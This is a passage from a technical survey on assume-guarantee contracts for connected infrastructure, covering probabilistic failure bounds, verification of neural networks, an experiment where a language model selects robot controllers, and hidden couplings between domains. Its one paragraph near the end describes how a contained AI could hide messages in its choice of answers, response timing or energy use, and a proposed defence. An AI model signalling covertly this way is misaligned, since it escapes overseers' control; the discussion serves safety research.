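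Monir and colleagues likewise prove that the contracts are correct if their search ends, but not that it always ends. With two components, the search ends with the largest possible balls as assumptions, but the weights can prevent this when there are three or more. When the requirement is to reach a target within a given time, they estimate the tolerance from samples (13 in their example), so even the first step holds only with 95 percent confidence.

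Narter and colleagues' program can miss a usable assumption because it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and never back. In one small example, the environment could satisfy the exact condition, but the program returns one that nothing can satisfy. In 16,000 random tests, the program never returned an invalid result. But when it had to find a sufficient condition, as it does for assumptions, it found the exact one in only 35 percent of the nontrivial cases.

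An exact alternative exists, but it can be much slower. On one family of problems, it took 62 seconds with five requirements of the form "this keeps happening" and more than five minutes with six. The approximate program took less than half a second with up to eight.

### Moving the boundary

When a search fails, Tan and colleagues suggest treating two or more components as one and running the negotiation again. Kanno and colleagues tested how much the choice of groups matters. Their theorem does not allow cycles of reliance. One way to avoid such cycles under every grouping is to let only one component make assumptions that its neighbours could physically violate.

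In the simulation, twelve pumps stand in a ring, and each feeds its own tank and the next pump's tank. The twelfth pump can run harder than the others. The first controller fails if it has to allow for everything the twelfth pump can do, but succeeds if it assumes that the twelfth pump stays within the normal range, which that pump is already required to do.

Even so, with every pump in its own group, most controllers could not meet their requirements. With all twelve pumps in one group, the controllers succeeded, but the calculation took 162 seconds. Two groups of six also succeeded, in 27 seconds. Three groups of four took 5 seconds, but one of them failed. Kanno and colleagues then drew the boundaries so that only pumps with loose requirements had neighbours in another group. All four of these groups succeeded, and the slowest took 5 seconds.

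Owners and regulators usually set the boundaries between domains, and they don't choose them to make proofs easier. If they have a choice, this result suggests putting the boundary where there is slack, such as at a large gas store, rather than in the middle of a tightly coupled process.

### A robot controller chosen by a language model

The searches described so far adjust the contracts on both sides. When the neighbours are fixed and one component is missing, the new component has to satisfy the neighbours' assumptions. The quotient, the weakest contract the missing component can have, includes these obligations, but someone writing the task by hand may leave them out. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) tested what happens when a language model designs the missing component.

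The system is a simulated warehouse robot that must drive 12 metres and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. A worker crosses its path, and the robot must stay at least 0.40 metres away. The components that detect people, estimate the robot's position and drive the wheels are fixed. Only the controller, which decides how fast the robot moves and turns, is missing.

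All three fixed parts assume a limit on how fast the controller turns the robot. The person detector is accurate to 0.30 metres only if the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view, because otherwise the camera image and the laser scan don't line up. The position estimate is reliable at a stop only if the robot has not turned faster than 1.0 radians per second in the two seconds before. The drive can't follow commands to turn faster than 1.0 radians per second.

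Damera and colleagues compared three ways of stating the task:

- The *derived requirement* comes from the quotient. It includes the turning limits and allows for errors and delays in what the controller is told.
- The *mission-only requirement* states the job and treats the fixed parts as perfect.
- A *natural-language task* describes the job, the errors and the turning limits in words, and leaves the designer to work out the safety margins.

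The quotient refers to the true distance to the worker, which is not available to the controller. The team therefore replaced it with a stricter condition on the reported distance. This condition starts with the required 0.40 metres and adds 0.30 for detection error, 0.04 for other tolerances, and allowances for how far the robot and the worker may have moved since the last observation. When a report is 0.4 seconds old, the reported distance must be about 1.4 metres for a stationary robot and about 1.6 for one at full speed, compared with 0.40 under the mission-only requirement.

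The language model was qwen3.8:27b, which has 27 billion parameters and ran on the same workstation as the simulator. For each version of the task, it had up to six attempts at writing a whole controller, then up to six at writing a smaller program to correct the commands of an existing controller. After each tested attempt, it was given the cases in which its design had failed. None of its designs passed in any of the three versions. The task was possible, since the researchers' handwritten controller passed all three sets of tests. A larger model might also have succeeded.

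The model then had to choose from 384 ready-made designs. The researchers also tested all of them in 482 simulated scenarios, so they know how many designs each requirement admits. The derived requirement admitted 12 designs, and all 12 kept the worker safe even when the fixed parts performed as badly as their contracts allow. The mission-only requirement admitted 112, of which 88 were unsafe under those conditions.

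Under the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12. Its first choice under the mission-only requirement happened to be safe, but three of its next twenty were not. The researchers ran further trials on the first of these three, which failed in only 8 of the 482 scenarios with the fixed parts at their worst.

They then ran the chosen designs in the full simulation, with the real detection, positioning and driving software.

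| Controller | Safe at the contract limits? | Ordinary trials passed | Trials near the limits passed | Closest to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, derived requirement | yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Model's first choice, mission-only | yes | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.57 m |
| Model's later choice, mission-only | no | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Model's choice, natural language | yes | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.22 m |
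| Hand-written to the letter of the mission-only requirement | no | 0 of 30 | not run | contact |

Thirty ordinary trials did not distinguish the unsafe design from the safe ones. Thirty successes in a row only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5 percent. The unsafe design failed 6 times in 22 when the researchers searched for a difficult case within the contracts, with large errors in the robot's position and the worker's reported location. Every fixed part kept its contract in all six failures. This failure rate applies only to that setting and not to everyday operation.

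Engineers often test a component alone, with perfect stand-ins for its neighbours. More of these tests would not have helped. Damera and colleagues prove that some safe and unsafe designs behave identically in all such tests.

A separate experiment used a controller that breaks a neighbour's assumption by spinning at 1.2 radians per second before it stops at the dock. It passed every mission-only test, but the derived requirement rejected it every time. In all nine live trials, the position estimate was wrong after the spin, and the robot reported that it had docked while it stood 26 centimetres away. The first version of the researchers' own hand-written controller had a similar fault. It turned at 1.9 radians per second, and only the derived requirement caught the mistake.

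The count of admitted designs is the strongest evidence in the experiment, since it covers the whole menu and doesn't depend on what the model chose. It supports using the derived requirement to filter designs. The experiment gives much weaker evidence that the model designs better when it receives a derived requirement, because the model made only one choice with it and one with the natural-language task, and both were safe. The whole experiment was also simulated, with one robot and one worker.

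The safety margins rule out some safe designs. The mission-only requirement admitted 24 safe designs, so the derived requirement must have rejected at least 12 of them. The loss grows when a neighbour gets worse. In a smaller test with 288 designs, the researchers doubled the permitted age of the detection reports to 0.8 seconds. The quotient itself admitted exactly the twelve designs that were still safe, but the stricter version, which relies only on what the controller can see, admitted none. The mission-only requirement admitted the same 120 designs as before because it does not depend on the neighbours' contracts.

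## Probabilities of failure and learned components

No gas company can promise that the gas shortfall *y* will stay within 8 percent in every hour of every winter, but its engineers may be able to show that on any given day, *y* exceeds 8 with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose the grid engineers show that on days when *y* stays within 8, the electricity shortfall *x* exceeds 6 with a probability of at most 1 in 2,000. The engineers can still combine these two promises, although neither is certain.

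The grid can exceed its limit in two ways. Either the assumption about gas fails, or it holds and the grid fails anyway. With A for the assumption and G for the guarantee,

P(G fails) = P(G fails and A fails) + P(G fails and A holds).

The first term is at most P(A fails). The second is P(A holds) × P(G fails given A), which is at most P(G fails given A). Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(assumption fails) + P(guarantee fails given the assumption).

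For the grid, this comes to 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015, or 3 days in 2,000.

A claim that a contract holds 99.9 percent of the time can mean much less than it seems, because a contract requires nothing when its assumption fails. Suppose a backup generator's contract guarantees power whenever the grid is down, and the grid is down on 1 day in 1,000. A generator that never starts still satisfies this contract on 999 days out of 1,000. A buyer needs to know how often the generator fails when the grid is down.

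### Adding and multiplying

For any two failures,

P(at least one happens) = P(first) + P(second) − P(both),

which is at most P(first) + P(second). Engineers can therefore add failure probabilities without knowing whether the failures are related. To find the probability that both happen, they need P(first) × P(second given first). They can replace the second factor by plain P(second) only if the failures are independent.

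Suppose a hospital has a grid connection and a gas-fired generator, and each fails on 1 day in 100. If the failures are independent, the hospital loses both on 1 day in 10,000. If every failure comes from a gas shortage that disables both, the hospital loses both on 1 day in 100.

Suppose 1,000 contracts each fail with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Adding these probabilities gives a bound of 10 percent on the probability that at least one fails. Assuming independence lowers this bound only slightly, to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent, but it greatly lowers the bound on the probability that many fail together. If failures are independent, the probability of ten or more is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Without independence, we know only that the expected number of failures is at most 0.1, so the probability of ten or more is at most 1 percent. This difference matters to emergency services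 that can handle only one failure at a time.

Testing so many contracts also requires many trials. Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that one contract fails at most once in 10,000 trials. To be 95 percent confident in all 1,000 bounds at once, they can divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally among the contracts, and each contract then needs about 99,000 trials without a failure.

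Contracts that rely on each other need a failure probability for each time step. Suppose the grid and the gas network have the hourly contracts from the circular proof, in which each network keeps its limit one hour longer than the other has. Suppose also that, after any safe history, each contract fails in the next hour with a probability of at most one in a million. The probability that at least one fails in that hour is then at most two in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability of a failure within a year is at most about 1.75 percent. The bound rises to about 17.5 percent over ten years, whereas an ordinary invariant would hold forever.

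This calculation doesn't require the two networks or successive hours to be independent, because the hourly bound holds after every safe history. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* depends on the same condition. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, regardless of what happened before, engineers have to add the error rates instead, and the guarantee becomes 1 − *n*ε. Over a thousand hours with an ε of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety then falls from 37 percent to zero.

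Nobody can establish a failure rate of one in a million per hour by watching a single network, because that would take about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years. Simulations can run faster, but then the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

### Rates that change when domains are connected

A contract that covers every input in a range stays valid whichever of those inputs the neighbour sends, but a failure rate may no longer be valid if the neighbour changes how often it sends each input.

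Suppose the gas network's control system fails on 1 day in 10,000, and all the failures happen when pressure in the pipes is low. Pressure is low on 1 day in 100, so the failure rate on those days is 1 in 100. The grid then gets a new AI scheduler that saves money by running more gas-fired plants in the evening, which makes low pressure ten times as common. The gas network now fails on 1 day in 1,000, although nobody has changed it and the grid has satisfied its guarantee throughout.

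An AI that minimises costs may well cause such a shift, because staying well below the limit is expensive and the contract doesn't require it. The unsafe robot controller passed every ordinary trial, which suggests that a failure rate measured under ordinary conditions can be very misleading.

Connected domains can also fail at the same time from a shared cause. A cold spell raises demand for both electricity and gas, and can freeze equipment in both networks. If both operators use the same AI model, a kind of forecast that the model handles badly could cause errors in both schedules in the same hour. A faulty update could cause simultaneous errors in every domain that installs it. Adding the failure rates still gives a valid bound if the rates hold under these conditions, but any backup plan that multiplies them becomes much too optimistic. The shared cause may also be missing from the declared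 interface, and then neither contract covers it.

### Probabilities inside a contract

Researchers have added these probabilities to contract theory in several ways. *Probabilistic contracts* covers reliability, the probability that a component behaves as promised, and availability, the share of time that it does. *Un modèle de raisonnement probabiliste basé sur les contrats Assume/Guarantee* (2008) lets a contract describe some inputs as random and leave others unpredictable, and shows that engineers can still analyse reliability one module at a time.

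Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, write probabilities into the assumptions and guarantees themselves. Such a contract could require, for every hour *n* of the day, that

P(*x*ₙ ≤ 6) ≥ 0.999.

Their motive is that worst-case designs tend to be overcautious. Some kinds of noise also make a worst-case guarantee impossible. Normally distributed noise, for example, has no largest value, so no fixed limit on the shortfall would hold with certainty.

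The condition above applies to each hour separately, so the probability of at least one bad hour in a day could be as high as 2.4 percent, the sum of the 24 hourly limits. The logic that Li and colleagues use can't state a probability for the whole day directly, because its probabilities apply only to values at a single time. They accepted this restriction so that a computer can turn the contracts into optimisation problems that standard software can solve.

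In the simplest case, the system is linear and the noise is normal, so the shortfall is normal too. The condition then becomes

mean + 3.09 × standard deviation ≤ 6.

With a mean of 3, the standard deviation can be at most 0.97. When a controller's own actions affect the noise, the standard deviation is an awkward function of those actions. Li and colleagues replace it with a simpler expression that is never smaller, so any controller that meets the simplified condition also meets the real one. If no controller meets the simplified condition, they try a looser one that every valid controller would meet. If no controller meets that either, the requirement is impossible. If some controller does, the method is inconclusive. They applied it to controllers for an aircraft's electric power network, among other examples.

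The method requires a known noise distribution, but a grid operator may not know how the errors of a neighbour's AI are distributed. A more cautious contract assumes only that the distribution belongs to a certain set and guarantees a bound that holds for every distribution in it. If the set contains all distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the factor of 3.09 rises to 31.6. With a mean of 3, the standard deviation can then be at most 0.095, about a tenth of what the normal distribution allowed.

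Engineers can choose a smaller set of distributions if they know more. The gas operator could assume that low pressure occurs on at most 1 day in 10, and its failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still hold under the new scheduler. If the set contains every distribution on the permitted range, the contract becomes the ordinary worst-case contract. The rule for adding failure probabilities likewise gives the worst case over every way the failures could be related.

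### Contracts for neural networks

Before engineers can estimate how likely a neural network is to meet its guarantee, they have to state the guarantee, and often they can't. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) noted in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that researchers had no agreed definition of correctness for such networks. Their early answer was to derive small contracts from the training data.

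A clustering program looks for groups of similar training inputs that all have the same correct label. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the group's label to every input in the region. If the proof succeeds, it yields a contract that assumes the input lies in the region and guarantees that the network gives it that label.

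They tried this on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. It used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. The team started from about 2.7 million labelled inputs and proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice. The proofs cover only those regions. Camera input is harder to cover, because even a modest colour image has 1.8 million numbers, and two pictures of the same red light can differ greatly pixel by pixel.

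Păsăreanu's 2023 talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* starts from the safety requirement for the whole system and derives what the learned component must do to meet it. The example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates from a picture of the runway how far a taxiing plane is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. Engineers model the rest of the plane, and a computer finds the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the plane stays within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The computer uses a slightly modified version of a method that Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer published in 2002 for software components.

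The result is a specification for a network that had none, and the specification tolerates some mistakes. When the plane is well to one side and pointing well off course, the network may wrongly report either that the plane is near the line or that it is heading almost straight, but not both. Păsăreanu thinks it may be impossible to prove that a large network meets such a specification in all lighting and weather, so she proposes in the talk to monitor the outputs instead.

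Păsăreanu also described a probabilistic version. The team measured how often TaxiNet confuses one position with another in 11,108 pictures, replaced the network and camera with the resulting table of error rates, and computed the probability that the plane leaves its safe range. Confidence intervals account for the limited number of pictures, but not for the possibility that the pictures misrepresent real conditions. The calculation also assumes that errors in successive pictures are independent. Glare or a skid mark can spoil several pictures in a row, in which case multiplying the error rates would underestimate the danger.

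For learned controllers, *Reasoning with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) uses a contract that specifies how much an error in the input can change the output. Engineers combine this contract with input-to-state stability to show that perception errors can't push the controlled system beyond a known bound. The contract resembles a limit on the network's gain, and it doesn't require engineers to define a correct output for every input.

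### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one argument

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a program that accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract. A user can prove it in the proof assistant Lean, test it in simulation, or assume that it holds with a stated probability and confidence. A proof counts as a probability of 1. For tests, the program computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, and for composed contracts it uses addition. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, their composition holds with a probability of at least

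*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

This follows from adding the two probabilities of failure, 1 − *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₂, so the contracts themselves needn't be independent. The program multiplies the confidence levels of the pieces of evidence, which assumes that those pieces are independent. This assumption makes little difference at high confidence. Two levels of 99.9 percent multiply to about 99.8 percent, and adding the chances of error instead also gives 99.8 percent.

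The main case study is a car that brakes automatically for the car ahead. It has a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of their three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees that its readings are accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if the air is clear. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports.

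These conditions cover about 35 percent of the cases, so the program runs all its tests on the other 65 percent. The table shows the lower bound, proven with 99.8 percent confidence, on the probability that the car keeps its distance.

| Testing time | Without the sensor guarantees | With the sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.9% | 49.1% |
| 15 minutes | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| 1 hour | 90.5% | 93.1% |
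| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

With the sensor guarantees, fifteen minutes of testing gave a better bound than eight hours without them. But a bound of 94.59 percent still allows a failure in about 1 case in 18. More testing would probably not help much, since the last four hours raised the bound by only half a percentage point. The combined bound also could never exceed 99 percent, because the team assumed that the brakes work as specified with that probability.

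The final figure combines proofs, assumptions and simulation results. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that a safety filter commands full braking whenever the car seems too close, and they also proved the argument about the median. They assumed the performance of the brakes, speedometer, radar and laser, and tested the remaining cases in simulation. The simulation used simple stand-ins for all three sensors, and the simulated camera only added a little random noise to the true distance. The study shows how to combine evidence about a component that has no specification, but no neural network produced the camera readings. The team left the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

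A stated benefit is that engineers need to retest only the components they change. This is safe for proofs, which hold for every possible history, but less safe for test results, because every probability in the program's theory is defined over the histories of the whole connected system. A new controller can change what the perception system encounters, and therefore how often it fails. The rule *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 also requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution. If the grid engineers test with a stand-in for the gas network and the gas engineers test with a stand-in for the grid, they can't simply combine their results. They would need a common simulator, or probabilities that hold for every distribution the other network might produce.

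### Splitting a single network

Contracts can also work inside a neural network. Duong, Shriver and colleagues noticed that the best verifiers run out of memory on deep networks (*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, 2025). Their program, CoVeNN, cuts a network into consecutive parts and has an existing verifier check each part separately. Each part guarantees a range for every number it passes on, and the next part assumes those ranges. Data flow in only one direction, so the proof isn't circular.

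The difficulty is finding ranges wide enough for the first part to guarantee and narrow enough for the second part to use. In a small example with two such numbers, the verifier first establishes ranges of ±5 and ±10, which are too wide to prove the property. Sample runs of the first part reach only ±2 and ±4, but samples can miss extreme cases. CoVeNN therefore tries ranges in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't confirm these, but its calculation establishes ±4 and ±7, which are narrow enough for the proof of the second part to succeed.

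Duong and colleagues tested 140 properties of seven networks that classify or reconstruct images. On their own, the verifier NeuralSAT proved 14 and the verifier αβ-CROWN proved 11. CoVeNN proved 95 when it used NeuralSAT as its verifier and 59 when it used αβ-CROWN. With NeuralSAT and only the initial ranges, it proved 45. For 42 of the properties, no program found a proof or a disproof. The largest network had 110 layers and about 706,000 parameters, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties after cutting it into three parts. The language model in the robot experiment has 27 billion parameters, about 38,000 times as many.

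These results are proofs, so they involve no sampling error, but they depend on the verifier being correct. Each one covers a single image. For a classifier, it proves that no change to the image within a small range alters the label, but not that the label is correct. To use such proofs in a car's contract, engineers would have to assume that the camera's images lie close to ones they have verified. In the bound on P(failure), the proof reduces the second term to zero if the verified labels are correct. The first term is then the probability of an image outside the verified regions, which engineers can only estimate from data.

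## Interactions that the interface leaves out

Every calculation about the grid and the gas network so far has used only the electricity shortfall *x* and the gas shortfall *y*. The results hold for the real networks only if these two variables capture every effect the networks have on each other. This can't be checked with composition theorems, because they take the component models as given, and a missing influence appears in none of those models.

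### What every composition theorem assumes

In contract theory, connecting two components means intersecting their sets of behaviours. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, take this idea from J. C. Willems, who treated a model as a law that excludes outcomes. Intersection describes two real networks correctly only under three conditions:

- The interface carries every influence that matters to the guarantees.
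- Both models mean the same thing by each variable.
- Connecting the components doesn't change how either of them behaves by itself.

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) gives an example relevant to the first condition, in which an amplifier's output equals its input. If a variable *T* is added to the theory, the same formula still describes the amplifier, with *T* free to take any value. Engineers can therefore write a contract without listing every variable in the rest of the system, but the contract has to hold for every value of *T*. If *T* is the temperature and the real amplifier drifts as it warms up, the contract is false, and nothing in the formula shows this.

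The second condition can fail even when the formulas match. Suppose the gas company reports *y* as an hourly average, while the grid's model uses *y* for the shortfall at every moment. An hourly average of 8 percent may mean ten minutes at 48 percent and fifty at zero. Both contracts contain the inequality *y* ≤ 8, so the composition check passes, but the power plants may shut down during those ten minutes.

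The third condition follows from using intersection, which can remove behaviours but not add them. But real owners may behave in new ways after their domains are connected. A gas company that now has a reliable power supply might stop maintaining its diesel compressors. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with road tests. If human drivers become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, a failure rate measured over a million test miles may no longer apply.

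### A price that nobody declared

The gas engineers derived their bound, *y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 3, from their equipment. The gain of 0.8 describes compressors that slow down when power is short, and the 3 points cover faults and ordinary swings in supply and demand. The engineers modeled the gas that traders sell as independent of the power supply.

In reality, suppose a power shortage raises the price of electricity. Gas traders expect the gas price to follow, so they keep gas in storage to sell later. If each point of electricity shortfall adds 1.4 points to the next hour's gas shortfall in this way, the correct bound is

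*y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 1.4*x*ₙ + 3 = 2.2*x*ₙ + 3.

The product of the gains is now 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 instead of 0.4, so no finite limits can support each other. If both networks start with full supply and then do as badly as the bounds allow, *y* passes 8 percent in the third hour, and *x* passes 6 percent in the fourth and 10 percent in the sixth.

Every check on the declared interface still passes. The grid's gain of 0.5 and the compressors' gain of 0.8 satisfy the small-gain condition. The price is a *hidden coupling*, an influence between domains that passes through no declared interface variable. The influence starts at *x* and ends at *y*, both declared, but neither model includes the path between them.

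A much weaker reaction would also have invalidated the proof. With *x* at 6, the original bound allows *y* to reach 7.8, which is 0.2 points below the limit of 8. The proof of those limits therefore fails if the traders' reaction adds more than about 0.03 points of gas shortfall per point of electricity shortfall. To keep *x* within 10 percent, the reaction can add at most 0.5 points per point.

Testing the gas network alone would not reveal the problem. Engineers can cut the power to a compressor and measure the change in flow, but this test doesn't affect the price of electricity. Records from past power shortages might show the larger gain, if there have been enough shortages and the traders haven't changed their habits since.

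The National Academy of Engineering's *Interdependencies in Civil Infrastructure Systems* (2002) reports that after California restructured its electricity industry, disruption sometimes cut off fuel to the plants that should have been generating the electricity needed to produce and distribute that fuel. It also reports that sharply rising wholesale power prices had effects across the region.

### Searching for missing influences

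Engineers can search for omissions systematically by checking for each of the four kinds of dependency between infrastructures defined in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). The first three columns below follow the paper's definitions and examples, as reproduced in Penn State World Campus course material. The last column applies the definitions to the two networks.

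| Kind | What makes the connection | Their example | In the grid and the gas network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | one system needs the other's material output | a railway and a coal-fired power plant | gas for power plants, power for compressors |
| Cyber | a system's state depends on transmitted information | computerised control of power grids | a data network that carries commands to gas valves |
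| Geographic | one local event can affect both | a power line and a data cable under the same bridge | a gas main and a power line at the same river crossing |
| Logical | any other mechanism, often human decisions | cheap petrol brings holiday traffic onto the highways | traders hold gas back when power prices rise |

The interface includes only the physical row. There may be a longer loop through the cyber row, because the data network also needs power. If a power shortage stops the network, the gas operators can't control their valves remotely, and the gas shortfall responds more strongly to *x* than it would through the compressors alone.

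With a geographic dependency, neither network has to influence the other. A flood at the river crossing is an outside disturbance that hits both at once. The worst-case bounds already cover the case where both outside disturbances are at their largest in the same hour, so the bounds still hold if the flood adds at most 2 points to *x* and 3 to *y*. A shared location is a bigger problem for failure probabilities, because it makes failures correlated.

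Logical dependencies are the hardest to find. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, attribute them to human decisions and give the example of a political development that raises one operator's risks and so another's prices. They report that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber dependencies and rarely include logical ones. To include them, analysts would need information about budgets, internal rules, staffing and plans, which engineers don't usually collect. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, found that researchers had still done little to work out how to measure them.

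Logical dependencies are defined as those that work through any mechanism that isn't physical, cyber or geographic. The four kinds therefore cover every dependency, but the definition gives engineers little help in finding the logical ones. An AI scheduler can also create a logical dependency by reacting to a price or a neighbour's published forecast that isn't in the interface. *System and Sector Interdependencies* cites a commission's warning that technical complexity can hide interdependencies until a major failure.

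### Two reports of no connection

A dependency can also go unnoticed when the models together contain it. Suppose the grid operator's model shows that a power shortage raises the power price, and the gas operator's model shows that a high power price causes a gas shortage. If a regulator asks each operator whether a power shortage can lead to a gas shortage through the market in its own model, both correctly answer no, because each model contains only one of the two steps.

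Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, describe the same situation with three points that may or may not be connected. One local authority knows that an infected person has met a second person. Another knows that the second person has met a vulnerable third. Neither authority's records connect the first person to the third, but the combined records do. Fong and Spivak call such a surprise a *generative effect*. Let Φ(A) be what someone observes of a system A, and let A ∨ B be the system that results from joining A and B. A generative effect occurs when

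Φ(A ∨ B) ≠ Φ(A) ∨ Φ(B).

Here Φ is true when the first and third persons are connected. It is false for A and for B, but true for A ∨ B. Combining the separate results can miss a connection but can't produce a false one, because joining systems never removes a link.

The number of missed connections can grow quickly. Adam and Dahleh, who developed the theory, consider a system with four states. One part can move it from state 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and the other from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 1. Separately, the two parts allow four routes from one state to another. Together they form a cycle, so every state can be reached from every other, which gives twelve routes. If state 1 is normal operation and state 4 is a disaster, neither part can take the system from normal operation to the disaster by itself, but the two together can.

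Contracts avoid this problem if each model allows every behaviour that can really occur. Suppose the full model has two possible outcomes, a low price with plentiful gas or a high price with scarce gas. If a price regulator excludes the high price, only plentiful gas remains. But if the engineers drop the price and record only the gas supply, the gas network's model allows both supply levels, and the regulator's rule excludes neither. The combined contract is then overcautious because it still allows scarce gas, but it covers all real behaviour.

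Leaving a variable out is therefore safe if the remaining model allows everything the component could do at any value of that variable. The gas engineers instead mistakenly kept only the behaviours that occur at ordinary prices, which amounts to fixing the price without declaring it as an assumption.

Adam and Dahleh stress that a generative effect depends on what someone chooses to observe, and that it disappears if the observer records the whole system. Where that isn't practical, they propose extracting an additional mathematical object from each system that describes what its concealed part could produce when connected. In most cases nobody could reconstruct the system from this object and the observation, which would suit owners who don't want to publish their models. However, they work out the method only for simple linear systems and for the question of whether two points in a network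 are connected. The object also comes from a model, so it can't reveal an influence that every model leaves out.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

An influence can also pass through a declared variable without violating any limit on it. For example, a laboratory may keep its power draw within the range agreed in its contract, but someone monitoring the power line may still learn which confidential experiment is under way.

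No single run shows such a leak, because a harmless laboratory that always draws the same amount could have produced the same reading. To find the leak, a verifier has to compare two runs with the same public schedule but different secret experiments. The requirement that the results match is called *non-interference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced. With public input *P* and output *O*, it requires for any two runs σ and σ′ that

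*P*(σ) = *P*(σ′) implies *O*(σ) = *O*(σ′).

An ordinary contract can't state this exactly, because it accepts or rejects each run by itself. A guarantee that accepted every laboratory with a constant power draw, at any level, would have to accept every possible run, so it would also accept the leaking laboratory. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) makes the same point about security policies in general and introduces logics whose formulas can compare several runs. *Quantitative Contract-Based Synthesis and Verification for CPS Security* (Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) also concludes that assume-guarantee contracts cannot express such security requirements.

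A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of behaviours. A component satisfies it if the component's whole set of behaviours is one of the members, so the requirement can depend on how behaviours compare with one another. Incer and colleagues build *hypercontracts* from hyperproperties. A hypercontract specifies which complete environments and which complete components are acceptable, and has its own versions of refinement, composition and quotient. Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues had earlier presented what they describe as the first interface theory for system-wide security in *Information-Flow Interfaces* (2020).

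Checking each component separately can miss a leak that appears only when components are combined, which is another generative effect. Suppose the laboratory encrypts a secret bit with a random key and publishes the result, while another domain publishes the key. Each publication looks random on its own, but together they reveal the secret.

A separate check can also be too strict. In Incer and colleagues' example, one component computes the correct public output when the secret is zero, and another does so when it is not. The quotient gives the requirement for a third component, which can meet it simply by passing on the first component's output when the secret is zero and the second's otherwise. The third component uses the secret, but the final output does not depend on it. A rule that no component may use the secret would therefore reject a secure system.

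Hypercontracts take a lot of space to write out. Incer and colleagues represent some of them by a list of the largest acceptable components. An ordinary property needs only one entry, but non-interference needs one for every rule that turns public inputs into outputs. Ten public input bits and one output bit require 2¹⁰²⁴ entries. For realistic systems, engineers would have to use formulas instead of the full list.

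A powerful AI inside a closed domain could leak information by hiding a message in its choice among several valid answers. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes proving that an answer is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, one could instead limit how much information the choice can carry. But a comment on the post points out that an AI might also vary how quickly it answers or how much energy it uses. A proof about the answer alone doesn't cover such signals.

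### Whether a model can cover the open world

Critics doubt that engineers can handle unlisted influences well enough to claim guarantees. Ammann quotes Andrew Dickson's example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The engineers could guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but not that the physical landing would succeed, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the program. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated, so a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work directly from a list of threats and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann also quotes, objects that a safety proof in an open world would require a perfect account of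 our own uncertainty.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, and has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The price example fits this description because no compressor, valve or power plant in it is faulty. Leveson's starting point is compatible with contract theory, since a composed contract is also a statement about the whole system. The disagreement is about whether engineers can list every interaction that the system's safety depends on.

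Ammann answers that overapproximation can allow for what engineers don't know exactly. If the real system still departs from the model, a runtime monitor detects this and switches the system to a more conservative mode. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model allows a set of behaviours for each person, and the verifier checks that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set.

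This works well for an unknown value of a known variable. The gas engineers can't predict the weather, but they can bound its effect, and their 3 points do so. For influences they haven't thought of, they could add a general allowance of *m* points:

*y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 3 + *m*.

The tightest limit on *x* is then (3.5 + 0.5*m*)/0.6, which is exactly 10 percent when the allowance *m* is 5 points. The proof now covers anything that adds at most 5 points to the gas shortfall, even if nobody has foreseen it.

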